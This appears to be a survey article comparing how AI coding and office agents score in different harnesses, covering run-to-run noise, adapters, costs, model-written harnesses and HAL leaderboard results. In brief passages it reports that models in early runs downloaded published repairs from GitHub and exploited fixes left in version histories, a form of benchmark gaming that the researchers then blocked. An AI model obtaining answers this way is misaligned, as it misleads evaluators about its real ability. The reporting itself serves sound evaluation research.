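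With lower-tier models the result reversed, and the native harnesses did better by 5 to 7 points, according to *FreeHand Agent Harness* (alokrm, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the project's documentation.

#### What the scores leave out

Freehand has no sandbox and no approval prompt. According to VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026), the project's documentation warns that commands run with the user's permissions and recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted code. In the invented example above, Freehand would run the tests and upload the changes without asking.

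Benchmarks of this kind usually grade only the finished work. A model that deletes the wrong folder in a disposable test environment fails one task, and the next starts from a clean copy, but the same command on a developer's laptop could destroy a week of work. The 5.1-point gain is therefore evidence about prompts, tools and memory, but not about whether people can do without approval prompts. Tests may also disable a harness's safeguards. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) turned off the vendors' approval and sandbox layers and isolated each run in its own virtual machine, so that all the harnesses worked under the same restrictions.

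### Comparisons that find little difference in accuracy

Arjmandi tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, running each model both in its own developer's software and in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The largest of these studies, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a popular open-source product. It divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks and 445 others.

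| Study | Difference in accuracy for the same model | Difference in use of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | 1.25 points for each model, in opposite directions | 1.2 to 1.6 times the cost per solved task |
| Vats and Golev | 0 to 8 points | Up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |
| Liu and Han | Usually under 5 points on the larger set | From under 10% to 4 times the cost |

Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness, a baseline the other two studies did not use. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. No harness seemed to reliably solve tasks that the others could not. When exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs, it was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7.

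*MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that people might delegate, found a similar result outside coding. Switching from a bare harness to a consumer product changed the outcome in 24.7% of comparisons, compared with 21.7% when a run was repeated. The average effect of the products on success was −0.05 points.

One of Liu and Han's results shows how easily noise in a single run can look like a harness effect. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap by a standard test.

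#### Where the costs come from

Liu and Han attribute the cost of a run to the fixed text a harness sends with every request, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. In their tests, the fixed text was 16,600 tokens for Claude Code and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Faisal's figure for Claude Code is about half as large, so the amount probably depends on the version and settings.

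A harness with a short prompt can still use many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on the hard tasks, compared with Claude Code's 104. Its history grew with each step, and it used the most tokens despite having the least fixed text. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode (4.28 yuan against 1.36). Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

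Vats and Golev's figure of 40 times is probably too high, because the Goose harness's token count may leave out repeated text that OpenCode's includes. With one of their models, Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of the tasks, which is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A harness normally sends its instructions and the whole conversation at every turn, which would take far more than 750 tokens. The same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000 tokens per turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. Arjmandi made a related mistake in the first version of his paper, where his software counted stored text twice for deepagents and made that harness look much more expensive than it was.

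### How much 80 tasks can show

In a paired comparison, both harnesses attempt the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the difference between them. Let d be the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ and n the number of tasks. If the two harnesses are about equally good, the standard error of the difference in pass rate is approximately

SE = √(d / n)

With 80 tasks and Liu and Han's figure of 13% for d, the standard error is √(0.13 / 80) = 0.040, or 4.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on either side of the measured difference. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side would take around 1,250 tasks.

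In Arjmandi's comparison, the developer's own software scored 1.25 points worse than deepagents with Opus 4.8 (interval from 10.0 points worse to 7.5 points better) and 1.25 points better with GPT-5.5 (interval from 4.4 points worse to 6.9 points better). These results are compatible with no difference but also with a gain as large as Freehand's, so they do not show that the harnesses are equal.

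An average near zero can hide larger effects in opposite directions. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's software did 9.0 points worse than deepagents on the 61 tasks from real projects but 23.7 points better on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs another test.

Liu and Han's estimates are more precise because they used more tasks. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. But Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of those tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to raise its score. Freehand's gain was measured on a wider range of work, so both results could be right.

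### Comparisons that find large differences

*Harness-Bench* has 300 office and programming tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing a repository, and gives partial credit. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on the 274 tasks without images. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 39.2 points higher, with 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

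Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so chance could account for part of these gaps. If a rerun changes 13% to 22% of outcomes, as in the two studies above, chance alone would separate the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses by an average of 4 to 5 points in the share of tasks completed in full. The measured gaps were 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.5 for GLM-5.3, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

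Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, reduced the noise by running each combination three times on 350 repair tasks. They tested seven general-purpose harnesses:

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 38.5% | 24.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 71.5% | 10.2 points |

Hermes Agent was the best harness and GenericAgent the worst for all three models, and the gaps between them are too large and consistent to be noise. GenericAgent was also the cheapest with each model, costing $12 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash where Hermes Agent cost $36, so part of the gap may reflect a deliberate trade-off of performance for lower cost. Without GenericAgent and a version of it modified by another program, the gaps between the best and worst harnesses shrink to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points. The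 last two are close to what Liu and Han found.

*ShellBench* (2026) found gaps of 13 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash and 9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro across five harnesses. Codex was the best harness for the Qwen model and the worst for Kimi. Liu and Han also found a reversal. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses they tested by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

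Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Different teams can submit results under different conditions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled tests.

### What causes the large gaps

#### Adapters

The biggest gap in *Claw-SWE-Bench* does not come from two harnesses at all. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness with two adapters, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. With a bare adapter it solved 19.3% of the tasks, and with the full adapter 71.2%. (An earlier version of the paper, which Liu and Han cite, gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

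With the bare adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text format that lists the changed lines with their line numbers and the surrounding text. One wrong number can make a patch useless, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the project. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the test software produced the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

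Among the patches that applied, 63% solved the task with the bare adapter and 72% with the full one. If the broken patches would have worked as often as the rest, bad formatting accounts for about 42 points of the 52-point difference. The 19.3% score therefore mostly reflects the model's ability to count lines rather than its ability to repair software.

A native harness also has to be adapted to run another company's model. *kw-bench* (2026) reports that running a DeepSeek model in Codex required turning off Codex's compaction, which works only through OpenAI's own service, and its patch and search tools, which the testers' connection could not call. The testers also had to specify the size of the model's context window in both Codex and Claude Code. A low score for Codex with a model like Kimi may therefore come from a reduced version of Codex. This can't explain Freehand's lead, because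 Freehand's developers ran each native harness with its own company's models.

#### Missing tools and cut-off replies

Goose's 25.9 with Qwen3.8-27B had a more specific cause. The model kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, although it could have read the same files through Goose's shell. Yao and colleagues found 69 calls to unavailable tools in 261 runs with Goose and none with OpenCode, which provides a file-reading tool. Other models switched to the shell. Even after Qwen recovered from the error, it often worked out what to do but never wrote the required files, so adding the missing tool might not have closed the whole gap.

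OpenCode did worse in Liu and Han's study largely because of the limit on the length of a single reply. When Qwen3.8-27B reached that limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the gain was not statistically significant. In both cases, a small change to the harness could recover much of the difference.

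#### Limits on time and context

Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs, 11 of which had already produced a correct repair. Anthropic's software reached it only once. If Arjmandi had counted unfinished runs as failures, as many tests do, deepagents would have fallen from 50% to 43%, and Anthropic's software would have scored six points higher than deepagents instead of one point lower.

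A limit on turns may explain the largest accuracy gap in Vats and Golev's study, where Goose solved four fewer tasks than OpenCode with the model MiniMax M2.5. Goose had to stop after 40 turns and OpenCode did not. Eight of Goose's failures with MiniMax came from this limit.

The harness also matters more when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 repair tasks with a window of 20,480 tokens. The better configuration solved 72 tasks and the other solved 43. With a large window, their scores on the same benchmark were close. Products with windows of up to a million tokens rarely constrain a model this much, so a gain like this may not carry over to them.

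#### Access to the answers

A harness can also look better because it helps a model find the published solution, if the comparison leaves that solution accessible. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The team discarded these runs and blocked the network. Zheng and colleagues found the repairs stored in some projects' version histories. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points after they removed these repairs.

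### Stronger and weaker models

Several results support the Freehand team's view that weaker models benefit more from decisions made in advance. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the weakest of the three models had the largest gap. Xu and colleagues' simple tools helped a small model most.

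But a model's strength alone doesn't reliably predict whether it needs a larger harness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model in Liu and Han's study, did at least as well with mini-SWE-agent as with either product, scoring 70% to 72% on the larger set compared with 70% with Claude Code and 67% with OpenCode. Based on the Freehand paper, Alfred and Bob expected Haiku 5.5 to do better in their prescriptive harness, but it did worse. *MultiVerse* found only a weak link between a model's score in the bare harness and its gain from a fuller one.

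Freehand may also be harder to use than a plain shell. The model must judge how long each command needs and which parts of its own history it can safely delete. mini-SWE-agent requires neither judgment, so a small model could do well there and still do badly in Freehand. In that case the reversal would reflect the model's ability to manage memory and time more than the effect of the tools.

Yao and colleagues estimated how much a developer could gain by matching the harness to the model. They used part of their tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using a single harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by less than 0.2. A developer choosing in advance therefore could not have gained most of the difference between the best and worst harness in their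 tables.

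## Harnesses written by models and trained into models

People designed most of the harnesses described so far by studying failed runs and changing a prompt, a tool or a limit. Language models can now do this work too. Researchers have also trained models on the behaviors that a good harness enforces, so that the models show them without the harness. Both developments make it harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness.

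### How a model searches for a better harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had a coding agent write harnesses for other models. Let M be a model with fixed weights and X the kind of task it has to do. Running M in a harness H on a task x produces a record τ of the run, drawn from p_M(H, x), and the record earns a reward r(τ, x), such as 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure. The goal is the harness with the highest average reward:

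H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)], with x drawn from X and τ from p_M(H, x)

Nobody can try every possible program, so the search proceeds by trial and error:

1. The system runs a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks and saves each one's code, scores and full run records in a folder.
2. The coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through the folders, works out why runs failed and writes new harnesses.
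3. The system runs the new harnesses on the search tasks, saves the results in the same way and starts another round.
4. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, it keeps those with the best accuracy for the amount of context they use and tests them on separate tasks.

In a text-classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the full records of the runs, but only 34.6% when it had just the code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%. A harness's decision about what to store can cause a failure many steps later, and a summary may omit the detail that connects the failure to that decision.

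On this task's test set, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness, and added less than a quarter as much context as that harness did. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports comparable results without an outside coding agent, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained both to edit its own harness and to solve the tasks.

### Fitting the harness to the test

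A search that tries many harnesses will favor lucky ones. Suppose 60 harnesses are equally good and each runs once on 89 tasks. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as Liu and Han found on hard coding tasks, each score has a standard error of √(0.13 / (2 × 89)), or 2.7 points. The best of the 60 scores will be, on average, about 2.3 standard errors, or 6 points, above the true rate. Rerunning the winner gives a score without this bias, but the harness may still suit those 89 tasks better than other tasks of the same kind.

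Testing on new tasks guards against both problems. The text-classification harness also outperformed the best hand-designed one on nine datasets not used in the search (73.1% against 70.2%). A mathematics harness that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used to develop it, although ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4.

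For Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, Lee, Nair and colleagues searched for a harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks. The result beat the best starting harness by 1.7 points with Opus 4.6 and 3.9 points with Haiku 4.5, or roughly two and four tasks. They argue that splitting such a small test would have weakened the search, and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which can reveal a stored answer but not a time limit or an instruction that happens to suit these tasks. *HERO* (2026) later reran the method on other benchmarks, keeping the evaluation examples and answers out of the agent's reach and retaining the starting harness if nothing scored better.

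### A harness for a chemistry task

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search on retrosynthesis, the problem of working out which starting molecules react to form a given product. In each of three rounds, a group of agents studied failed runs on 500 training tasks and proposed changes, which a main agent combined. The agents' instructions allowed only changes that would help a whole class of tasks.

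The finished harness has a tool that proposes starting molecules from a library of known reactions, another that checks each proposal, and a third that verifies the final answer. The table shows results on 100 new tasks.

| Model | Shell only | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 48% |
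| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 38% |

The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tripled its score and came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol with a shell. Much of this gain probably comes from extension, because the library supplies chemistry that the model may not know. Part of it may come from formatting. The grader compares answers as text, but the same molecule can be written in several ways, such as `CCO` and `OCC` for ethanol. The harness rewrites answers in a standard form, so a correct answer in the wrong notation can still get credit, much as the full adapter in *Claw-SWE-Bench* recovered repairs from badly formatted patches.

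### Improving a harness and using one

Models that are better at solving tasks are not necessarily better at improving a harness. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models revise the written skills that other models used. On one benchmark, the seven also revised the other models' prompts and memories. The average gains from the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on each of three benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on one of the benchmarks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

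In one task, Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to filter a stream of data for events that mark the end of a job. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each read the failed run and wrote a skill. The two skills had the same sequence of steps, and Opus could solve the task with either one. Finding a missing step in the record of a finished run is apparently much easier than carrying out the whole task.

The benefit varied widely with the model using the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain was 19.3 points for the mid-strength Qwen3-235B, 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models had less room to improve, though Opus still failed a quarter of the tasks.

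The weak model had plenty of room to improve but made poor use of the help. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of runs, compared with 96% for Opus. After loading one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, versus 76% for Opus, and strayed further from them as the run went on. A low score with a good harness can therefore mean that the model cannot follow long instructions.

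The finding about improvers may not hold for harder kinds of revision. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), models also decide how to conduct the search. Newer models generally produced better harnesses in that setting, and 7 of 10 pairs of models differed clearly.

### Harness-Zero: training on corrected steps

An evolved harness adds instructions and tool definitions to every model call, and each kind of work may need a different harness. Ye and colleagues tried to train the effects of an evolved harness into Qwen3.5-9B so that the model could work in a plain harness with one shell tool.

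During training, a second agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reviews every step before it runs. This reviewer has a version of the evolved harness rewritten as advice, but it cannot see the answers or look inside the model's sandbox. Suppose the model is filling in a spreadsheet that already contains some example cells:

1. The model proposes to finish, without having checked that the examples are unchanged.
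2. The evolved harness would have run this check itself and blocked the finish if it failed. The plain harness has no such check.
3. The reviewer therefore replaces the proposal with a shell command that compares the old and new files.
4. The plain harness runs the command, and the result enters the conversation as if the model had thought of the check.
5. The model continues from there. The rejected proposal and the reviewer's comments stay out of the record.

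Ye and colleagues then trained the model to imitate the corrected runs and removed both the reviewer and the evolved harness.

| Setup for Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, before training | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Evolved harness, before training | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Plain harness, one trained model per domain | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
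| Plain harness, one model trained on all three | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

The 44.3% average combines three separately trained models. A single model trained on all three domains kept about two-thirds of the gain from the evolved harness. The lead over 41.7% is also small for tests of this size. When Ye and colleagues repeated the spreadsheet training with different random seeds, the score ranged from 43% to 49%. Still, the trained models roughly matched the untrained model with its evolved harness, while using 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task.

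Habits such as checking a file transferred well, but knowledge of chemistry transferred less completely, probably because a library of reactions is harder to learn from 500 runs than a routine for using the library.

### Why runs from the richer harness are poor training data

It would be simpler to record successful runs in the evolved harness and train on those. But the two harnesses offer different actions. To put a molecule into standard form, the model might make one of these calls, shown here in simplified form:

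```
evolved harness:  smiles_check("OCC")
plain harness:    execute("python3 standard_form.py OCC")
```

A model trained on the first call learns to use a tool that the plain harness doesn't have and to act on instructions that will later be missing from its context. The reviewer avoids this by writing every correction as an action the plain harness can run.

Ye and colleagues compared several sources of training data for the chemistry task, with 500 runs from each:

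| Source of the training runs | Success of those runs | Trained model in the plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the evolved harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in the evolved harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Corrections without the harness's advice | 44.2% | 11% |
| Corrections by a reviewer with the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
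| Corrections with the harness's advice | 59.4% | 30% |

Training on Sol's runs in the evolved harness reduced the score from 12% to 3%, because the model kept calling missing tools until it ran out of turns. Training on Sol's runs in the plain harness did not help either, because those runs rarely contain the mistakes a small model makes, so the model doesn't learn from them how to recover. In the other two domains, models trained on such runs often repeated the same command at least five times.

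The comparison also shows that a stronger model's help was not enough without the evolved harness's advice. But the word "corrections" understates Sol's role in chemistry, where it replaced 88% of the steps. It replaced only 15% in the app tasks, where the gain was larger.

### Lists of valid actions

The amount of help in the harness during training also affects what a model learns. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. They compared three levels of guidance:

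- **Low:** a one-line description of each tool.
- **Middle:** the same descriptions, plus a list at every step of the tools that are valid at that moment.
- **High:** the list, longer descriptions that explain when each tool works, and a line stating what the character is carrying.

When the character is standing at a closed drawer, the list includes opening the drawer but not taking a pen from it, so the model doesn't have to remember to open the drawer first. The simulator can produce this list because it contains all the rules and the exact state of every object. A robot in a real kitchen has no such source, which makes the list privileged information. Incalmo's suggestion service used only facts that the agent had already discovered. The line about what the character is carrying is also less privileged, since a harness could work it out from earlier calls.

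According to Kim and colleagues, earlier studies of ALFWorld usually gave models the complete list of feasible calls and rarely mentioned this as an assumption. Such help can raise success rates without extra training. On chores involving two objects, GPT-5 Mini succeeded 17.1% of the time with low guidance and 61.0% with high guidance.

Kim and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. When they added the richer guidance only after training, the models recovered little of its benefit. With one training method, the 7B model scored 22.5 points lower than when it had that guidance during training too. Testing a model with a better harness than it trained with may therefore understate what it could have done if it had trained with that harness.

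### Renaming and regrouping the tools

To find out whether the models had learned the chores or just the commands, Kim and colleagues changed the tools after training. Moving to a drawer took these three forms:

```
original:   Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
renamed:    NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
regrouped:  ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The regrouped version reduced 13 tools to five without changing what the character could do, and the prompt described the new tools. Models trained with low guidance could still use the tools when they were renamed, but not when they were regrouped. After training, one version of the 7B model succeeded on only 2.7% of tasks with the regrouped tools, down from 13.5% before any training.

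A better training method produced strong scores on the original tools but did not solve this problem. With low guidance, 81% of the model's calls to the regrouped tools had an invalid format. It invented tools such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, much as Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose didn't have. With high guidance, under 5% of calls were invalid, and success fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. The list of valid tools can't by itself explain the high-guidance model's resilience, because the middle-guidance model also had the list and 75% of its calls were invalid. But each model kept its level of guidance during the test, so the high-guidance model also had more help adapting to the new tools.

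### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separate task competence (knowing how to solve a problem) from interface competence (being able to carry out the solution in a particular harness). They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model's successful runs. On a test of function calling, training in a harness with native tool calls raised the score in that harness from 44.6% to 53.8%. In a harness that required a different JSON format, the same training lowered the score from 33.5% to 0.1%.

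This collapse could mean that the model had lost knowledge of the tasks or that it could no longer use the second format. To distinguish these explanations, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues devised "harness rehearsal", in which the instructions already contain the solution and the model only has to carry it out. One exercise tells it to list the files in a folder and create a new file named after the first one. The table shows scores in one target harness per benchmark, after training on task solutions from other harnesses, on rehearsal in the target harness, or on both:

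| Benchmark | Untrained | Task solutions | Rehearsal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% |
| Medical records | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% |

The rise from 8.5% to 58.8% in function calling overstates the gain, because either kind of training alone made the model worse than it was at the start. Together, they raised its score 14.2 points above the untrained model's. Still, a tester who saw only the 8.5% would have wrongly concluded that the task solutions had taught the model nothing useful. The puzzles give the clearest evidence that the solutions did help, because the rehearsal for them consisted only of copying out a given answer, which could not have taught the model to solve new puzzles.

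Training on three harnesses at once largely prevented the collapse. Reinforcement learning in one harness also did little or no harm in the others, which seems to conflict with the 2.7% that Kim and colleagues reported. The studies used different models and training procedures, and the regrouped tools were new to Kim and colleagues' models, so reinforcement learning may reduce the problem without removing it.

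### What a score means after training

Once training has moved part of a harness into a model, comparing the model with and without the harness no longer cleanly separates their contributions. After Harness-Zero, Qwen3.5-9B's score in the plain harness partly reflects behaviors that began as code in the evolved harness. The new score fairly measures what the trained model can do. But if the evolved harness now added little to that score, it could still have contributed a lot to the model's ability through training.

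Testing a model in an unfamiliar harness can also understate its ability, even when every model gets the same harness. Testers can look for signs of this by counting malformed calls and calls to missing tools, and by also running the model in a harness it knows. They could also use the rehearsal exercises, whose instructions contain the solution. A model that fails these has trouble with the interface, so its score on the real tasks is weak evidence of whether it could solve them.

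The training experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, usually trained on one narrow kind of work. Frontier models may adapt more easily if their training covers many interfaces, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain.

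## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and government testing: reporting what a harness adds

Testers have to run several models in several harnesses to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or an unsuitable harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team led from Princeton University, is a public collection of such results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. Earlier testers had run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

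### Specialist and general harnesses

Earlier researchers built specialist harnesses for most of the benchmarks on HAL. The one for bug repair is SWE-agent. The one for CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, is CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct the model toward that task.

Kapoor and colleagues also built a general harness, in which the model acts by writing Python, and ran it unchanged on three benchmarks. Two of these had valid results for both the general harness and a specialist one, with 12 comparisons on each benchmark. The specialist harness was more accurate in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but the general one was cheaper in 20 of the 24.

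On the third benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, the specialist harness was invalid because its prompt included examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, when they had a language model search the transcripts.

HAL records the cost of every run, and costs can differ far more than accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 cost $171 in the SeeAct harness and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in Browser-Use, but their accuracy differed by only two points. Because both the model and the harness changed, this comparison can't separate their effects. Claude models were more accurate in Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models were more accurate in SeeAct.

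### Whether the model or the harness explains more

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analyzed HAL's results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from the general harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year as models improve, so a hundredfold saving is worth about two years of progress.

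With the same model, the general harness was usually cheaper, so a saving this large probably comes from a cheap model in the specialist harness matching an expensive model in the general one. HAL's cost figures also leave out the discount for cached text, according to its *CORE-Bench Hard* page. This omission exaggerates the cost of harnesses that resend a long history at every step.

The ranking of the models changed with the harness too. Gundlach and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings:

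τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, τ was 0.17, so about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the rankings were largely the same.

To compare the influence of models and harnesses, Gundlach and colleagues started with this regression:

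logit(accuracy) = a + b · log(cost) + benchmark effect

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to a one-point gain near 0% or 100% than to one near the middle. The benchmark effect accounts for differences in difficulty between tests. Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). The team then ran the regression twice more, once with an effect for each model and once with an effect for each harness. Adding the harness effects improved the fit more than adding the model effects did.

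This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark. Including the benchmark effect first keeps an easy benchmark from inflating a harness's effect. But the effect of a harness that appears only on CORE-Bench has to fit only that benchmark, while each model has a single effect that must fit all of them. If a model is good at science and bad at browsing, its effect will fit neither well, and the regression will understate how much the model matters. Cost may also absorb some of the models' influence, since stronger models tend to be more expensive.

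Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reached a more cautious conclusion from a larger set of HAL results. Their statistical model let the effects of models and harnesses vary by benchmark and task. They found that models and harnesses were about equally likely to be the larger source of variation overall, but they estimated an 84% probability that changing the harness has a larger effect than changing the model on which tasks an agent solves.

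### Two models in two harnesses

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses, with these invented success rates:

| | Plain harness | Full harness | Average | Gain from the full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |
| Model B | 44% | 60% | 52% | 16 points |
| Average | 37% | 65% | 51% | 28 points |

Model B is 14 points ahead in the plain harness, and model A is 10 points ahead in the full one. The main effect of the harness is the difference between the column averages, 65 − 37 = 28 points. The main effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, 2 points in B's favor. The interaction is the difference between the models' gains from the full harness, 40 − 16 = 24 points.

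If the interaction were zero, the full harness would add the same amount to both models, and one number would describe the gain. Here, the harness adds 28 points on average, but neither model gains 28 points. Including a third model would also change the average.

Shares of variance can be just as misleading. In this table, the harness accounts for 84% of the variation among the four scores, the interaction for 15%, and the model for less than 1%. Yet the two models' scores differ by 14 points in one harness and 10 in the other. The model's share is small because B's lead in the plain harness nearly cancels A's lead in the full one. Adding a weak model C, which scores 4% in the plain harness and 8% in the full one, raises the model's share to 74% and lowers the harness's to 16%, although A, B and the harnesses haven't changed.

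Differences between harnesses help explain why published comparisons disagree. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose three models with similar coding scores and ran them on 100 bug repairs in three harnesses, from minimal to elaborate. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one attempt in 200, so some of them are probably due to chance.

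IBM's Exgentic test compared five general-purpose harnesses in six environments. According to the blog post *Scaffolding myth* (2026), the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variance and the choice of harness 0.6%. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, changing one model's harness added 11.0 points, while two changes of model added 5.1 and 6.0. *DeltaScience* compared only one pair of harnesses, though, and another pair might have shown a much smaller gap. *MedicalHarness* (2026) has a more informative design. It runs every model in every harness several times and reports the interaction between model and harness separately from variation between repeated runs.

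Large reversals in ranking may be uncommon. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a new harness changes scores but roughly preserves the ranking, and argues that a harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. Reversals are more likely between models of similar strength, which are also the models people most want to compare.

HAL's own results include a reversal. In December 2025, the HAL team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gave these scores for CORE-Bench Hard:

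| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

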